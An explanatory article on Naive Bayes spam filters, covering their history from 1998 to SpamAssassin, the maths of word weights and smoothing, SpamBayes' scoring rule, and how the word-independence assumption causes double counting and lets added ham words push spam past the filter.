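# Naive Bayes spam filters and the weaknesses created by treating words as independent

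## How a Naive Bayes filter learns from counted words

A Naive Bayes spam filter sorts e-mail into spam (unsolicited bulk mail) and ham (legitimate mail) by comparing the words of a new message with those of older messages that have already been sorted. It is named partly after Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence changes a probability. It is called "naive" because, within each class, it treats the presence of each word as unrelated to the presence of any other. This lets the filter estimate a probability for each word separately and multiply the results. The simplification misdescribes language, since words such as "free" and "prize" tend to appear together.

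Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues pointed out in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000) that, strictly speaking, a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to thousands of people, not because of its wording. A filter that reads the text therefore uses the wording as a proxy. They argued that this proxy is usable because the language of spam forms a genre of its own and its topics rarely come up in ordinary mail.

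The filter makes a false positive when it classifies ham as spam, and a false negative when it classifies spam as ham. The reader can delete a false negative in a second, but a false positive may hide a job offer. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) estimated that false positives are about ten times as bad for most users. He also noted that they become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop checking their spam folder.

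Before counting, the filter splits each message into tokens, which are usually words but may also be pieces of a header or link. In Graham's first version, a token could contain letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs, and any other character ended it. These rules affect the probabilities the filter learns. Five months later, Graham (2003), *Better Bayesian Filtering*, distinguished upper from lower case and marked tokens from the subject line, addresses or links. The number of distinct tokens in the filter rose from about 23,000 to about 187,000. The word "free", which previously had a single spam probability of 76%, now had a probability of 98% in a subject line and 65% in the body of a message.

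The filter then discards the order of the tokens and keeps only a bag of words, a list of tokens with the number of times each occurs. "You have won a free prize" and "feel free to skip the prize ceremony" each produce a bag containing one "free" and one "prize", and neither bag records that a colleague wrote the second sentence.

### From two papers in 1998 to a component of SpamAssassin

Programs applied Bayesian methods to e-mail as early as 1996. Graham traced the research literature on Bayesian spam filtering to two papers from a single conference in 1998, one by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin and the other by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) at Stanford and Microsoft Research. The second paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, set the pattern for later academic work. The Stanford and Microsoft group turned each message into a list of yes-or-no features. These were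 mostly words, plus about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu or whether the message had an attachment. The group kept the 500 features that best indicated whether a message was junk, trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. With words alone, 97.1% of the messages that the filter called junk were junk, and it caught 94.3% of all the junk. With all three kinds of feature available, the figures rose to 100% and 98.3%.

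The group's results were worse in a more realistic trial, in which they trained a filter on a year of one user's mail and ran it on all 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked three legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories of little interest to the user. The third was junk mail that somebody had forwarded with a remark at the top. This error shows a limit of the bag of words, since a quoted advertisement contributes the same tokens as the advertisement itself.

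Two years later, Ion Androutsopoulos's Greek group released two public test collections. One, Ling-Spam, mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists. The other used personal mail and was built for *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000). Androutsopoulos contributed 618 legitimate messages from his own mailbox, and the group replaced each word with a number to protect his correspondents. They also ran the 58 keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000 on the same mail. Even when made case-insensitive, the patterns caught only 53% of the spam, and the group judged the Naive Bayes filter far superior.

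Few mailboxes used this method until Graham's essay of August 2002. He had spent about six months writing rules by hand. Searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives, but the last few per cent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more ham. Counting words immediately worked better and revealed evidence he would not have thought of. The token "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, proved as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no ham.

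He told USENIX in an interview that he had only invented a variant of the idea that worked well and was easy to implement. He reported far better results than Pantel and Lin, whose filter had caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. In 2003 he offered some reasons: they had trained on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, ignored the headers, and not biased the filter against false positives. These are informed guesses, because he had not tried to reproduce their experiment. His own figures come only from his own mail. By January 2003 he had counted five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate of 0.06%, but he thought the sample was too small to trust.

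Naive Bayes filters are still in use. Apache SpamAssassin, a free filter for mail servers and personal mailboxes, reached version 4.0.2 in August 2025 and includes a Bayesian learner. A user or administrator trains it on sorted mail with the sa-learn command. SpamAssassin adds the learner's result to a message's total score, along with the results of handwritten rules, blocklists and other tests, so word counts alone rarely decide how a message is classified. SpamBayes and Bogofilter, two other well-known filters, use similar learners. According to Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the learning parts of the three programs differed in 2008 mainly in how they split mail into tokens. The rule they share departs in some ways from textbook Naive Bayes and is easier to understand after seeing the textbook version.

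### From Bayes' rule to a sum of weights

Write P(spam | message) for the probability that a message is spam, given its words. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of quantities that a program can hope to estimate from sorted mail:

P(spam | message) = P(spam) × P(message | spam) / P(message)

P(spam) is the prior, the share of spam in the mail before anyone looks at the content. P(message | spam) is the probability that a spam message would consist of exactly these words. The same equation holds for ham. Dividing one by the other removes P(message), which is hard to estimate and does not help to choose between the classes, and leaves the odds:

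P(spam | message) / P(ham | message) = (P(spam) / P(ham)) × (P(message | spam) / P(message | ham))

The prior odds are easy to estimate by counting messages, but P(message | spam) is hard to estimate. Even the 500 yes-or-no features in the filter of Sahami and colleagues allow 2^500 possible combinations, or about 3 followed by 150 zeros. Nearly every new message has a combination that never appeared in the training mail, so a filter that counted whole messages would estimate its probability as zero in both classes.

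Probability theory allows an exact expansion, one word at a time. For the words "free", "prize" and "today" it runs:

P(free, prize, today | spam) = P(free | spam) × P(prize | free, spam) × P(today | free, prize, spam)

The last factor asks how often "today" occurs in spam that already contains both "free" and "prize". Three words might be manageable. With fifty, the last factor would require a stock of spam messages that share the other forty-nine, and nobody has one. The independence assumption removes the difficulty by decree. Once the class is known, it holds, the presence of one word carries no information about any other, so P(prize | free, spam) is simply P(prize | spam). For a message of n tokens, the whole expression becomes a product:

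P(message | spam) = P(token 1 | spam) × P(token 2 | spam) × … × P(token n | spam)

Each factor in the product is a likelihood, the estimated probability of a word given a class. The product is usually wrong as a probability, but the filter can still classify a message correctly as long as the product is larger for the right class.

The multinomial model is the version of Naive Bayes best suited to word counts. It treats each class as an urn of tokens and a message as a series of draws, with replacement, from one of the urns. The likelihood of a word in a class is its share of the tokens in that urn, and a word that occurs three times in a message contributes this factor three times. The number of ways to arrange the tokens is the same for both classes, so it cancels out of the odds. The model also assumes that message length does not depend on class.

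To estimate a word's share of the urn, the obvious method is to divide its count by the total number of tokens in that class. It breaks down as soon as a word has never occurred in one of the classes, because a single factor of zero wipes out the rest of the product. The usual repair is smoothing, which adds a small constant a to every count:

P(word | class) = (count of the word in the class + a) / (total tokens in the class + a × vocabulary size)

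The denominator includes the vocabulary size because the constant a is added to the count of every word in the vocabulary, and the probabilities must still add up to one. Setting a = 1 gives Laplace smoothing, which treats each word as if it had appeared once more in each class than it did.

One more step makes the result easier to compute and to read. The product of several hundred small numbers can become too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The weight of a token is the natural logarithm of P(word | spam) divided by P(word | ham). A positive weight points to spam and a negative one to ham. The message score is then

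score = ln(P(spam) / P(ham)) + weight of token 1 + weight of token 2 + … + weight of token n

and the filter compares it with a threshold. Training involves no search for the best weights. The program makes one pass through the sorted mail and counts, and when a new message arrives with a label, it adds that message's tokens to the counts. This is much of the method's appeal. It also means that the weight of a word depends only on the counts for that word and on the class totals, and stays the same whatever other words surround it.

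### A filter trained on eight messages

In a very small example, a filter is trained on four spam and four ham messages, with 20 tokens in each class and a vocabulary of 10 words. The example uses four of these words, and the other six account for 8 of the spam tokens and 12 of the ham tokens. With a = 1, every denominator is 20 + 1 × 10 = 30.

| Token | Count in spam | Count in ham | Likelihood in spam | Likelihood in ham | Ratio | Weight |
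|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 5 | 0 | 6/30 | 1/30 | 6 | +1.79 |
| free | 4 | 1 | 5/30 | 2/30 | 2.5 | +0.92 |
| today | 3 | 3 | 4/30 | 4/30 | 1 | 0 |
| meeting | 0 | 4 | 1/30 | 5/30 | 1/5 | −1.61 |

Suppose the message "free prize today" arrives. The training mail has equal numbers of spam and ham messages, so the prior odds are 1 and don't affect the result. Multiplying the word ratios gives 2.5 × 6 × 1 = 15, so the odds are 15 to 1 for spam, a probability of 15/16 or about 94%. In logarithms, the score is 0.92 + 1.79 + 0 = 2.71. The message "meeting today" has a ratio of 1/5, or odds of 5 to 1 for ham.

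The prior can change these results considerably. If nine out of ten messages in a mailbox were ham, the prior odds of spam would be 1/9, and the odds that "free prize today" is spam would fall to 15/9, a probability of about 63%. Graham left out the prior because the proportion of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour and seemed worthless to him as a predictor.

Whether odds of 15 to 1 are enough to block a message depends on what happens to blocked mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed that a filter should block a message only when the odds for spam exceed λ, where λ is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative. They set λ to 999 for a filter that deletes blocked mail, which matches the 99.9% certainty that Sahami and colleagues had required. For a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, they thought 9 reasonable,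 or 1 if the recipient does not mind giving the sender extra work. As scores, these thresholds are 6.91, 2.20 and 0. "Free prize today" scores 2.71, so it would be blocked at the two lower thresholds but not at the highest.

The strictest setting, λ = 999, was hard to satisfy. On Ling-Spam, the plain version of the filter caught about 74% of the spam, and 99.4% of what it blocked was spam, so it blocked roughly two of the 2,412 legitimate messages. Because each of those counted as much as 999 missed spam messages, the filter's total weighted error was more than four times that of having no filter. One configuration avoided false positives entirely, but only with exactly 300 word features and the full training collection, and a user could hardly know that number in advance. The group concluded that the filter was not viable for anyone who deletes blocked mail unread, although it helped consistently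 at the lower thresholds.

In the small filter, the strongest spam word is also the one for which the data say least. "Prize" has never occurred in ham, but 20 tokens of ham cannot show whether it is rare there or impossible. The smoothing constant fills the gap. Because the two classes have equal totals, the ratio for "prize" is (5 + a) / a, and it depends heavily on a number that somebody simply chose:

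| Constant a | Ratio for "prize" | Ratio for "free" | Ratio for "meeting" | Odds for "free prize today" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 1/5 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 3.73 | 1/41 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 3.97 | 1/401 | 1,989 |
| 0 (no smoothing) | infinite | 4 | 0 | infinite |

Lowering the smoothing constant a from 1 to 0.1 hardly changes the ratio for "free", which appears in both classes of the training mail, but it raises the ratio for "prize" from 6 to 51. Without smoothing, the ratio for "prize" is infinite, so the filter would block any message containing the word unless the message also contained "meeting". A message with both words would have a probability of zero in both classes, and its odds would be zero divided by zero. The choice of a can also decide whether a message is blocked. At the strict threshold of 999, "free prize today" passes the filter when a is 1 or 0.1, but the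 filter blocks it when a is 0.01.

Graham dealt with the same problem by trial and error. He calculated a spam probability for each token, counting its occurrences in legitimate mail twice to reduce false positives, and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. A token that had occurred only in spam could therefore contribute odds of at most 99 to 1. When his collection had grown to about 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate messages, he raised the upper limit to 0.9999, which allows odds of 9,999 to 1. He combined the probabilities using Naive Bayes with equal priors, but included only the fifteen tokens whose probabilities were farthest from the neutral value of 0.5.

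### Counting words or recording their presence

The 1998 filter by Sahami and colleagues and the Greek group's 2000 filter used the Bernoulli model, which records only whether each word is present in a message, rather than the multinomial model, which counts occurrences. Both models make the same independence assumption. In the Bernoulli model, P(present | class) is the share of messages in a class that contain the word. The likelihood of a message is a product over the whole vocabulary, with a factor of P(present | class) for each word that is present and 1 − P(present | class) for each word that is absent.

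The five occurrences of "prize" in the table of token counts could come from one spam message or from all four, so the table does not determine what such a filter would learn from the eight messages. Suppose the occurrences come from three spam messages. With one imaginary message added to each class for "present" and one for "absent", the likelihood that "prize" is present is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 4/6 in spam and (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6 in ham. Its presence therefore multiplies the odds for spam by 4, while its absence multiplies them by (2/6) / (5/6) = 0.4, which is mild evidence for ham. In the multinomial model, a word that does not occur has no effect on the odds.

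The models differ more when a word is repeated. A message that contains "prize" three times has a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 in the multinomial filter, while the ratio stays at 4 in the presence-or-absence filter. Some programs count each word at most once per message but ignore missing words. This third model can give different scores from the other two.

### SpamBayes' rule

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that the programmer Tim Peters began in 2002, after Graham's essay. By 2008 people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times, according to Nelson and colleagues, who chose it as the target of their attacks. Its last version was a preview in December 2008, but Bogofilter and the learner in SpamAssassin used the same approach to scoring. Much of the scoring rule comes from Gary Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003).

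The rule starts from messages rather than tokens. For each word w, let b(w) be the share of spam messages that contain it and g(w) the share of ham messages that contain it. The raw score of the word is

p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

This is the probability that a message containing the word would be spam if half of all mail were spam. Robinson chose that assumption so that a message would not become harder or easier to block merely because its recipient gets a lot of spam.

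Raw scores have the familiar trouble with rare words. A word that has occurred in one message, a spam message, gets a score of 1. Robinson's remedy was to mix the raw score with a prior belief about words in general:

f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score to assume for a word the filter has never seen, and s is the strength of that assumption. He suggested s = 1 and x = 0.5 as starting points. A new word then scores 0.5. A word seen only in one spam message scores 0.75 instead of 1, and one seen in ten spam messages and no ham scores about 0.95. Smoothing serves the same purpose in the multinomial model, but this formula shows more clearly that confidence should grow with the number of messages that contain the word.

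SpamBayes then picks the tokens whose scores lie farthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. This selection resembles Graham's, but SpamBayes combines the scores differently. Robinson used a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate significance tests. If k numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their logarithms follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. A result far out in the tail of that distribution means that too many of the numbers are near zero for chance to explain.

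SpamBayes makes the calculation twice. The first time it uses the scores f(w), and the resulting tail probability, H, comes out near 0 when the message contains many strong ham words. The second time it uses 1 − f(w), and the result, S, comes out near 0 when there are many strong spam words. The final score is

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

which is near 1 for clear spam and near 0 for clear ham. By default, the program labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. It writes the label into the message, for instance as an extra header line, and SpamBayes' list of frequently asked questions leaves it to the user or the mail program to decide what to do next.

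Suppose that in the same eight training messages, "prize" occurred in three spam messages and no ham, "free" in three spam messages and one ham message, and "today" equally often in both. Then f is 0.875 for "prize", 0.7 for "free" and 0.5 for "today", which is left out of the calculation. For "free prize today", H is about 0.91, S is about 0.16, and I is 0.88. The multinomial filter gave the same message a 94% probability of being spam. SpamBayes would classify it as unsure, which seems reasonable with only eight training messages.

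The two methods differ more when a message contains strong evidence in both directions. Take five tokens, three with a score of 0.99 and two with a score of 0.01. In Graham's formula, two of the spam words cancel the two ham words, and the remaining spam word gives a spam probability of 99%. In SpamBayes, H is about 0.05 and S about 0.002. Both are small, so I comes to 0.52. Robinson's example was a message from a friend who forwards a piece of spam while discussing spam, much like the one that had tripped the filter of 1998. He wrote that filters that multiply probabilities tend to become certain that such a message is spam as soon as the spam words outnumber the others. In *How low can you go?*, a message to the project's mailing list, Peters (2003) described the older combination as reaching "an absurd level of confidence" in these cases, whether or not it was right.

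According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the chi-square scheme became the default after many testers reported excellent results. Another contributor, Rob Hooft, then found a cleaner way to combine the two internal scores, which improved detection of the middle ground. Nelson and colleagues observed that too much mail given the third verdict, "unsure", is almost as troublesome as too many errors, since someone has to read it.

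Robinson also argued that his rule avoids the false assumption in Naive Bayes. Fisher's method assumes independence only in its null hypothesis, which is that a message is a random collection of unrelated words. Everyone knows from the start that this hypothesis is false, and the purpose of the calculation is to reject it. When "sex" and "porn" appear together, their connection helps produce the extreme value that leads to rejection. Robinson conceded that the combined number is therefore not a real probability, and that nobody knew whether the handling of independence explained why his rule outperformed Naive Bayes in tests.

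His argument is more about what the final number means than about how the rule gathers evidence. SpamBayes is still closely related to Naive Bayes in that it scores each word from that word's own counts, and two words that always occur together still count as two pieces of evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe the method as assuming that tokens affect the verdict independently, and they note that training on one word leaves the score of every other word unchanged.

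Both kinds of filter take in text from strangers when they score a new message and when they add old messages to their counts, and an attacker can exploit either step. In evasion, the attacker changes a message so that a trained filter misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the filter learns the wrong weights.

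## What the independence assumption does to the score

The independence assumption lets the filter multiply word likelihoods, but it applies only within each class, so words may still be related across all mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "free" and "prize" each occur in 50% of spam and 10% of ham, independently within each class. Each word then occurs in 30% of all mail, but 43% of the messages with "free" also contain "prize", because a message with "free" is more likely to be spam and spam often contains "prize". The filter handles this association correctly because it comes entirely from the class.

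The assumption fails when words are still associated within a class. Some spam advertises lotteries and some advertises mortgages, so a spam message that contains "prize" is more likely than other spam to contain "winner".

The filter cannot account for such associations because each word's weight is fixed. In the small filter trained on eight messages, "free" adds 0.92 to the score both in "free prize today" and in "feel free to call". Domingos and Pazzani (1997) proved more generally, in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, that when features have a limited set of values, such as present or absent, the classifier can only add up one fixed weight per feature value.

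Logistic regression and other methods also add up fixed weights. In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (2003), Rennie, Shih and colleagues therefore attribute the relatively poor results of Naive Bayes to how it chooses its weights. It sets each weight from the counts of a single word, so when several words carry the same evidence, it counts that evidence more than once. Adding the weights creates a different weakness, because a sum of separate weights cannot represent evidence that lies only in a combination of words.

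### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose "prize" multiplies the odds for spam by 6, as in the small filter, and "winner" occurs in exactly the same messages as "prize", in spam and ham alike. Once "prize" has been found in a message, "winner" adds no information, so with equal priors the true odds stay at 6. But the filter has a ratio of 6 for each word, so it multiplies them and reports 36. Each additional word that always appears with these two multiplies the odds again.

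| Words that always occur together | True odds | True probability | Filter's odds | Filter's probability | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.857 | 6 | 0.857 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.857 | 36 | 0.973 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.857 | 216 | 0.995 | 5.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.857 | 1,296 | 0.999 | 7.17 |

The inflated odds can change how the filter handles a message. The true odds of 6 are below a threshold of 9, but two words are enough to push the filter's odds above it. Four words push them above 999, the strict threshold for deleting mail.

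Words seldom overlap so completely. Suppose "prize" and "winner" each occur in 30% of spam and 5% of ham, which again gives each word a ratio of 6. They occur together in 24% of spam and 2% of ham, so the true ratio for the pair is 12. The filter still multiplies 6 by 6 to get 36, three times the true ratio. It would get 36 for any amount of overlap, because it uses only the counts for single words, which don't measure how often the words occur together.

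Double counting can also favour one class over another. Rennie and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that separates documents about Boston from those about San Francisco. They assumed that each city's name is equally common in its own class and that "San" and "Francisco" rarely appear apart. Every mention of San Francisco then adds two weights, while a mention of Boston adds one. If a document mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times, the score includes five weights for Boston and six for San Francisco, so the classifier picks the wrong city.

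Rennie and colleagues suspected the same effect in real data. They trained a classifier to find stories about barley in a collection of Reuters news. Counting the training documents gave prior odds of about 1 to 228 that a story was about barley, or −5.43 on the logarithmic scale. The classifier made somewhat fewer errors when they replaced this figure with −94.6, or odds of about 1 to 10^41. No plausible prior is that small, so the adjustment must have been offsetting a large surplus of evidence for barley from the word weights. They thought the independence assumption was the likely cause. However, they had picked the most extreme case from several smoothing values, and it used a constant of only 0.0001. As the small filter showed, a tiny constant can inflate the weights of rare words by itself.

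Their remedy was to rescale the weights of each class. In a classifier with many classes, each class has its own list of weights, the logarithms of its word likelihoods. They divided each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in the list:

normalised weight = ln P(word | class) / sum over all words of |ln P(word | class)|

Dividing every word's weight in a class by the same number prevents the class from winning merely because its weights are larger overall. Because this divisor does not depend on which words occur together, the evidence from a pair such as "San" and "Francisco" is still double counted.

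Rennie and colleagues tested the rescaling only together with a second change, which was to estimate the weights for a class from all the documents outside it. They intended this change for collections where some classes have far fewer training documents than others. On Industry Sector, a collection with 105 classes of uneven size, the two changes together raised accuracy from 58.2% to 88.9%. Most of that gain probably has little to do with word dependence. Other researchers got about 85% from the plain classifier by tuning the smoothing constant, and Rennie and colleagues got similar results when they did the same. On 20 Newsgroups, where every class has about 1,000 documents, the two changes raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.7%.

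None of these collections consisted of spam and ham. With only two classes, everything outside spam is ham, so estimating weights from the other class doesn't change the comparison. A spam filter could therefore gain only from the rescaling, and the experiments did not measure that effect separately. When the paper came up on the SpamBayes developers' list, Peters (2004) called it interesting but doubted that any of it applied directly, because SpamBayes had moved so far from classical Naive Bayes.

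Another approach is to shrink the total according to the length of the message. Kołcz and Yih derived such a correction in *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* (2007) by treating Naive Bayes as a way of pooling expert opinions. In a logarithmic pool, the experts' weights add up to one, so the result is an average, and adding experts who agree does not make it more extreme. If each word is an expert with equal weight, four words with a ratio of 6 give pooled odds of 6. This is correct if the words always occur together but too low if they are independent, since the true odds would then be 1,296.

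### A pair of words that matters only in combination

Double counting makes the filter too confident, but the independence assumption can also leave it with no evidence. Suppose every spam message contains either both of two words or neither, and every ham message contains exactly one of them. Suppose also that all four possibilities are equally common and that the rest of the text is the same in both classes.

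| Message contains | Share of spam | Share of ham | Score from the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| both words | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| neither word | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| only the first | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| only the second | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Each of the two words occurs in half of the spam and half of the ham, so its ratio is 1 and its weight is zero. The two words together are enough to classify every message correctly, but the filter scores them separately and so cannot distinguish spam from ham. More training mail would not help, because the weights are already right for each word on its own.

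If half of all mail is spam, the two words are also independent in the mailbox as a whole, because each occurs in half of all messages and they occur together in a quarter. A test for association in unsorted mail would therefore find none, although within each class, whether one word appears determines whether the other does.

In an "exclusive or" pattern, an example belongs to a class when exactly one of two features is present. Domingos and Pazzani tested their naive Bayes classifier on this pattern, with six irrelevant features added and 128 training examples. It was right 46.1% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. When they replaced the two relevant features with a single feature that recorded their combination, accuracy rose to 100%.

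A spam filter can treat phrases as tokens, as Sahami and colleagues did with "be over 21". Choosing which word combinations to include is difficult. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has almost 50 million pairs, and most of them occur too rarely for a reliable estimate.

Strength of association is an unreliable guide to which features to join. Domingos and Pazzani constructed a problem with six features on which the plain classifier was 92.8% accurate. Joining the two most strongly associated features lowered accuracy to 90.1%. Testing the possible pairs on the training data instead led to a pair with very weak association, and joining that pair raised accuracy to 96.9%. Even a strong violation of the independence assumption may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and repairing it can make the classifier worse.

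### Why the verdict can still be right

A filter that compares a score with a threshold only needs to put the message on the correct side. Domingos and Pazzani illustrated this with an example in which the true probabilities of the two classes are 0.51 and 0.49. A classifier that reports 0.99 and 0.01 is badly wrong about the probabilities, but it still picks the more probable class.

Their theorem for two classes makes this exact. It assumes zero-one loss, which means that every error costs 1, whichever class it affects, and a correct verdict costs nothing. The best decision is then to choose the more probable class. Let p be the true probability that a message with these features is spam. Let r be the filter's product for spam, including the prior, and s its product for ham. The filter makes the best possible decision about the message if and only if

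p ≥ 1/2 and r ≥ s, or p ≤ 1/2 and r ≤ s.

The condition can hold even if r and s are inaccurate and the words are not independent. If p is 0.51, calling the message spam is the best possible decision, but it will still be wrong 49% of the time. The filter is optimal on a whole mailbox only if the condition holds for every message in it, and nobody can check that without knowing the true probabilities.

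When words are duplicated, the condition can hold or fail. In an extreme case, "prize" and "winner" always occur together, and the message also contains one independent word that points to ham. If the ham word's ratio is 1/5, the true odds are 6/5 and the filter reports 36/5, so both favour spam. If the ratio is 1/10, the true odds are 6/10, which favours ham, but the filter reports 36/10 and chooses spam. If it is 1/50, both favour ham. The filter misclassifies the message only when the ham word's ratio is between 1/36 and 1/6.

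Domingos and Pazzani plotted the general form of this example. If p is the probability of spam given the duplicated word and q is the probability given the independent word, the best rule with equal priors chooses spam when q is greater than 1 − p. Naive Bayes chooses spam when q is greater than (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). The two rules disagree only in two narrow regions, which cover about a tenth of the possible combinations of p and q, even though the duplicated word severely violates the independence assumption.

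They also proved that the condition holds in half the volume of all possible combinations of p, r and s. This is only weak reassurance, because a classifier whose scores had nothing to do with the truth would also agree with the best decision half the time. The result shows that a classifier can make good decisions even when its probabilities are inaccurate, but experiments are needed to find out how often a real filter meets the condition.

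Domingos and Pazzani compared Naive Bayes with three other learning methods on 28 public data sets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis, chess endgames and congressional votes. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees, on 19 of the sets and less accurate on nine. Many of the sets had features that were strongly associated within classes, but the average strength of association explained at most 4% of the variation in Naive Bayes's accuracy relative to each of the other methods. This is good evidence that dependence alone does not ruin the classifier, although none of the sets contained e-mail.

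Part of the explanation is how much a method has to estimate. A flexible method can represent more complicated patterns, but with few examples it also learns chance patterns in the sample. In artificial problems with rules too complicated for Naive Bayes, it was still more accurate than C4.5 with up to 1,000 examples, even though its error would have stayed above roughly 30% with any amount of data and C4.5 would eventually have reached 100% accuracy.

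### When dependences cancel

The theorem on zero-one loss leaves open which kinds of dependence keep a score on the correct side. The computer scientist Harry Zhang worked out an answer in 2004, which Asafu-Adjei and Betensky, in *A Pairwise Naïve Bayes Approach to Bayesian Classification* (2015), summarise. Zhang also assumed two classes and zero-one loss, but he let each word depend on other words, called its parents, as well as on the class. For each word, one calculates how much the parents change its probability within a class:

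P(word | parents, class) / P(word | class)

Dividing the value for spam by the value for ham gives the word's effect on the odds. Multiplying these effects for all the words in the message gives a dependence factor, D, and

true odds = filter's odds × D.

In the milder example with "prize" and "winner", "winner" occurs in 30% of spam but in 80% of the spam that contains "prize". In ham, the figures are 5% and 40%. D is therefore (0.8 / 0.3) / (0.4 / 0.05) = 1/3, and multiplying the filter's odds of 36 by D gives the true odds of 12. At a threshold of even odds, the filter's classification would be wrong only if D were below 1/36.

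D can equal 1 even when the dependences are strong. If the presence of "prize" doubles the probability of "winner" in both spam and ham, the two effects divide out and the filter's odds are exactly right. Dependences can also cancel across a message, as when a pair of spam words makes the filter overstate the odds for spam by a factor of three and a pair of ham words makes it overstate the odds for ham by the same factor.

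Asafu-Adjei and Betensky also report a simpler condition, which Ludmila Kuncheva established for two features that are either present or absent. Naive Bayes is optimal if the priors are equal and the covariance of the features is the same in both classes. For two words, the covariance is the share of messages that contain both, minus the share expected if the words were independent. Suppose the expected shares are 9% of spam and 0.25% of ham, and the covariance is 1.75 percentage points in each class. The true shares are then 10.75% and 2%. Adding the same amount to both shares doesn't change which is larger, so a message with both words is still more likely to be spam.

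The ratio between the shares has nevertheless fallen from 36 to about 5.4. At a threshold of 9, the filter would block the message, although the true odds are too low to justify blocking it. Unequal priors cause the same problem, because they multiply the two shares by different numbers before the comparison. Asafu-Adjei and Betensky note that Kuncheva's guarantee fails in that case. Spam filters rarely have equal priors, and their users rarely consider the two kinds of error equally bad.

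### Calibration, unequal costs and chosen words

A filter's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 97% of the messages it rates 97% likely to be spam really are spam. Neither Zhang's condition nor that of Domingos and Pazzani guarantees calibration. Double counting pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a filter may report 99.9% when the evidence justifies only 86%.

Calibration matters when a filter must be cautious about blocking mail. A threshold of 999 is meant to ensure that at most one blocked message in 1,000 is ham, but this works only if the estimated odds are accurate. Domingos and Pazzani left unequal error costs to future work. In practice, an administrator can ignore the nominal probability and choose the threshold by counting errors on sorted mail. One of Domingos and Pazzani's examples suggests how much adjusting the threshold can help. They considered rules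 that assign an example to a class if it has at least a certain number of features, such as 8 out of 25. Naive Bayes wrongly accepted examples with only six or seven. In preliminary trials on such rules with fewer than 18 features, adding a suitable constant to the score removed every error.

Changing the threshold cannot correct the order in which the filter ranks messages. In a paper on ranking, Zhang (2004) noted that Naive Bayes classifies surprisingly well but estimates probabilities poorly. Suppose one message contains two words that always appear together, each with a ratio of 6, and a second message contains a single word with a ratio of 10. The true odds of spam are 6 and 10, but the filter calculates 36 and 10. Both messages are classified as spam if the threshold is even odds, but the filter ranks the first higher even though the second is more likely to be spam. Any threshold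 between 10 and 36 would therefore block the first message and deliver the second.

The favourable experiments also tested classifiers on data from the same source as the training data. Domingos and Pazzani trained on a random two-thirds of each data set and tested on the rest, so nobody had chosen the test examples to cause errors. A spammer can choose words that do cause them. Suppose four words always occur together and are five times as likely to appear in a ham message as in a spam message. Together they justify dividing the odds for spam by 5, but the filter divides by 5 for each word, or by 625 in total. If a spammer adds all four to a message with odds of 100 to 1 for spam, the filter's odds fall to 0.16, and the message passes if the threshold is even odds. Without the repeated counting, the odds based on the training mail would still be 20 to 1 for spam.

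## When a single word decides the verdict

A single word can move the score as far as that group of four if it has enough weight or occurs often enough. A word is decisive in a message if deleting every copy of it would change the verdict. Whether a word is decisive depends on the rest of the message as well as on the word's own weight.

In the small filter trained on eight messages, "prize" has the largest weight. Deleting it from "free prize today" lowers the odds of spam from 15 to 2.5. If the threshold is even odds, the filter still classifies the message as spam, so "prize" is not decisive. If the threshold is 9, deleting either "prize" or "free" would let the message through, so both words are decisive.

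The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. Deleting a word removes its weight from the score once for every copy, so a word is decisive if it supports the verdict and its total contribution is larger than the margin. Even a large weight may not be enough in a message full of similar evidence, though a tiny one can be in a close case.

A spammer can do the same with words that point to ham. Adding "meeting", which has a ratio of 1/5, lowers the odds that "free prize today" is spam from 15 to 3, still above a threshold of even odds. Adding it again lowers them to 0.6, and the message passes. "Meeting" is now decisive, because without it the odds would be 15.

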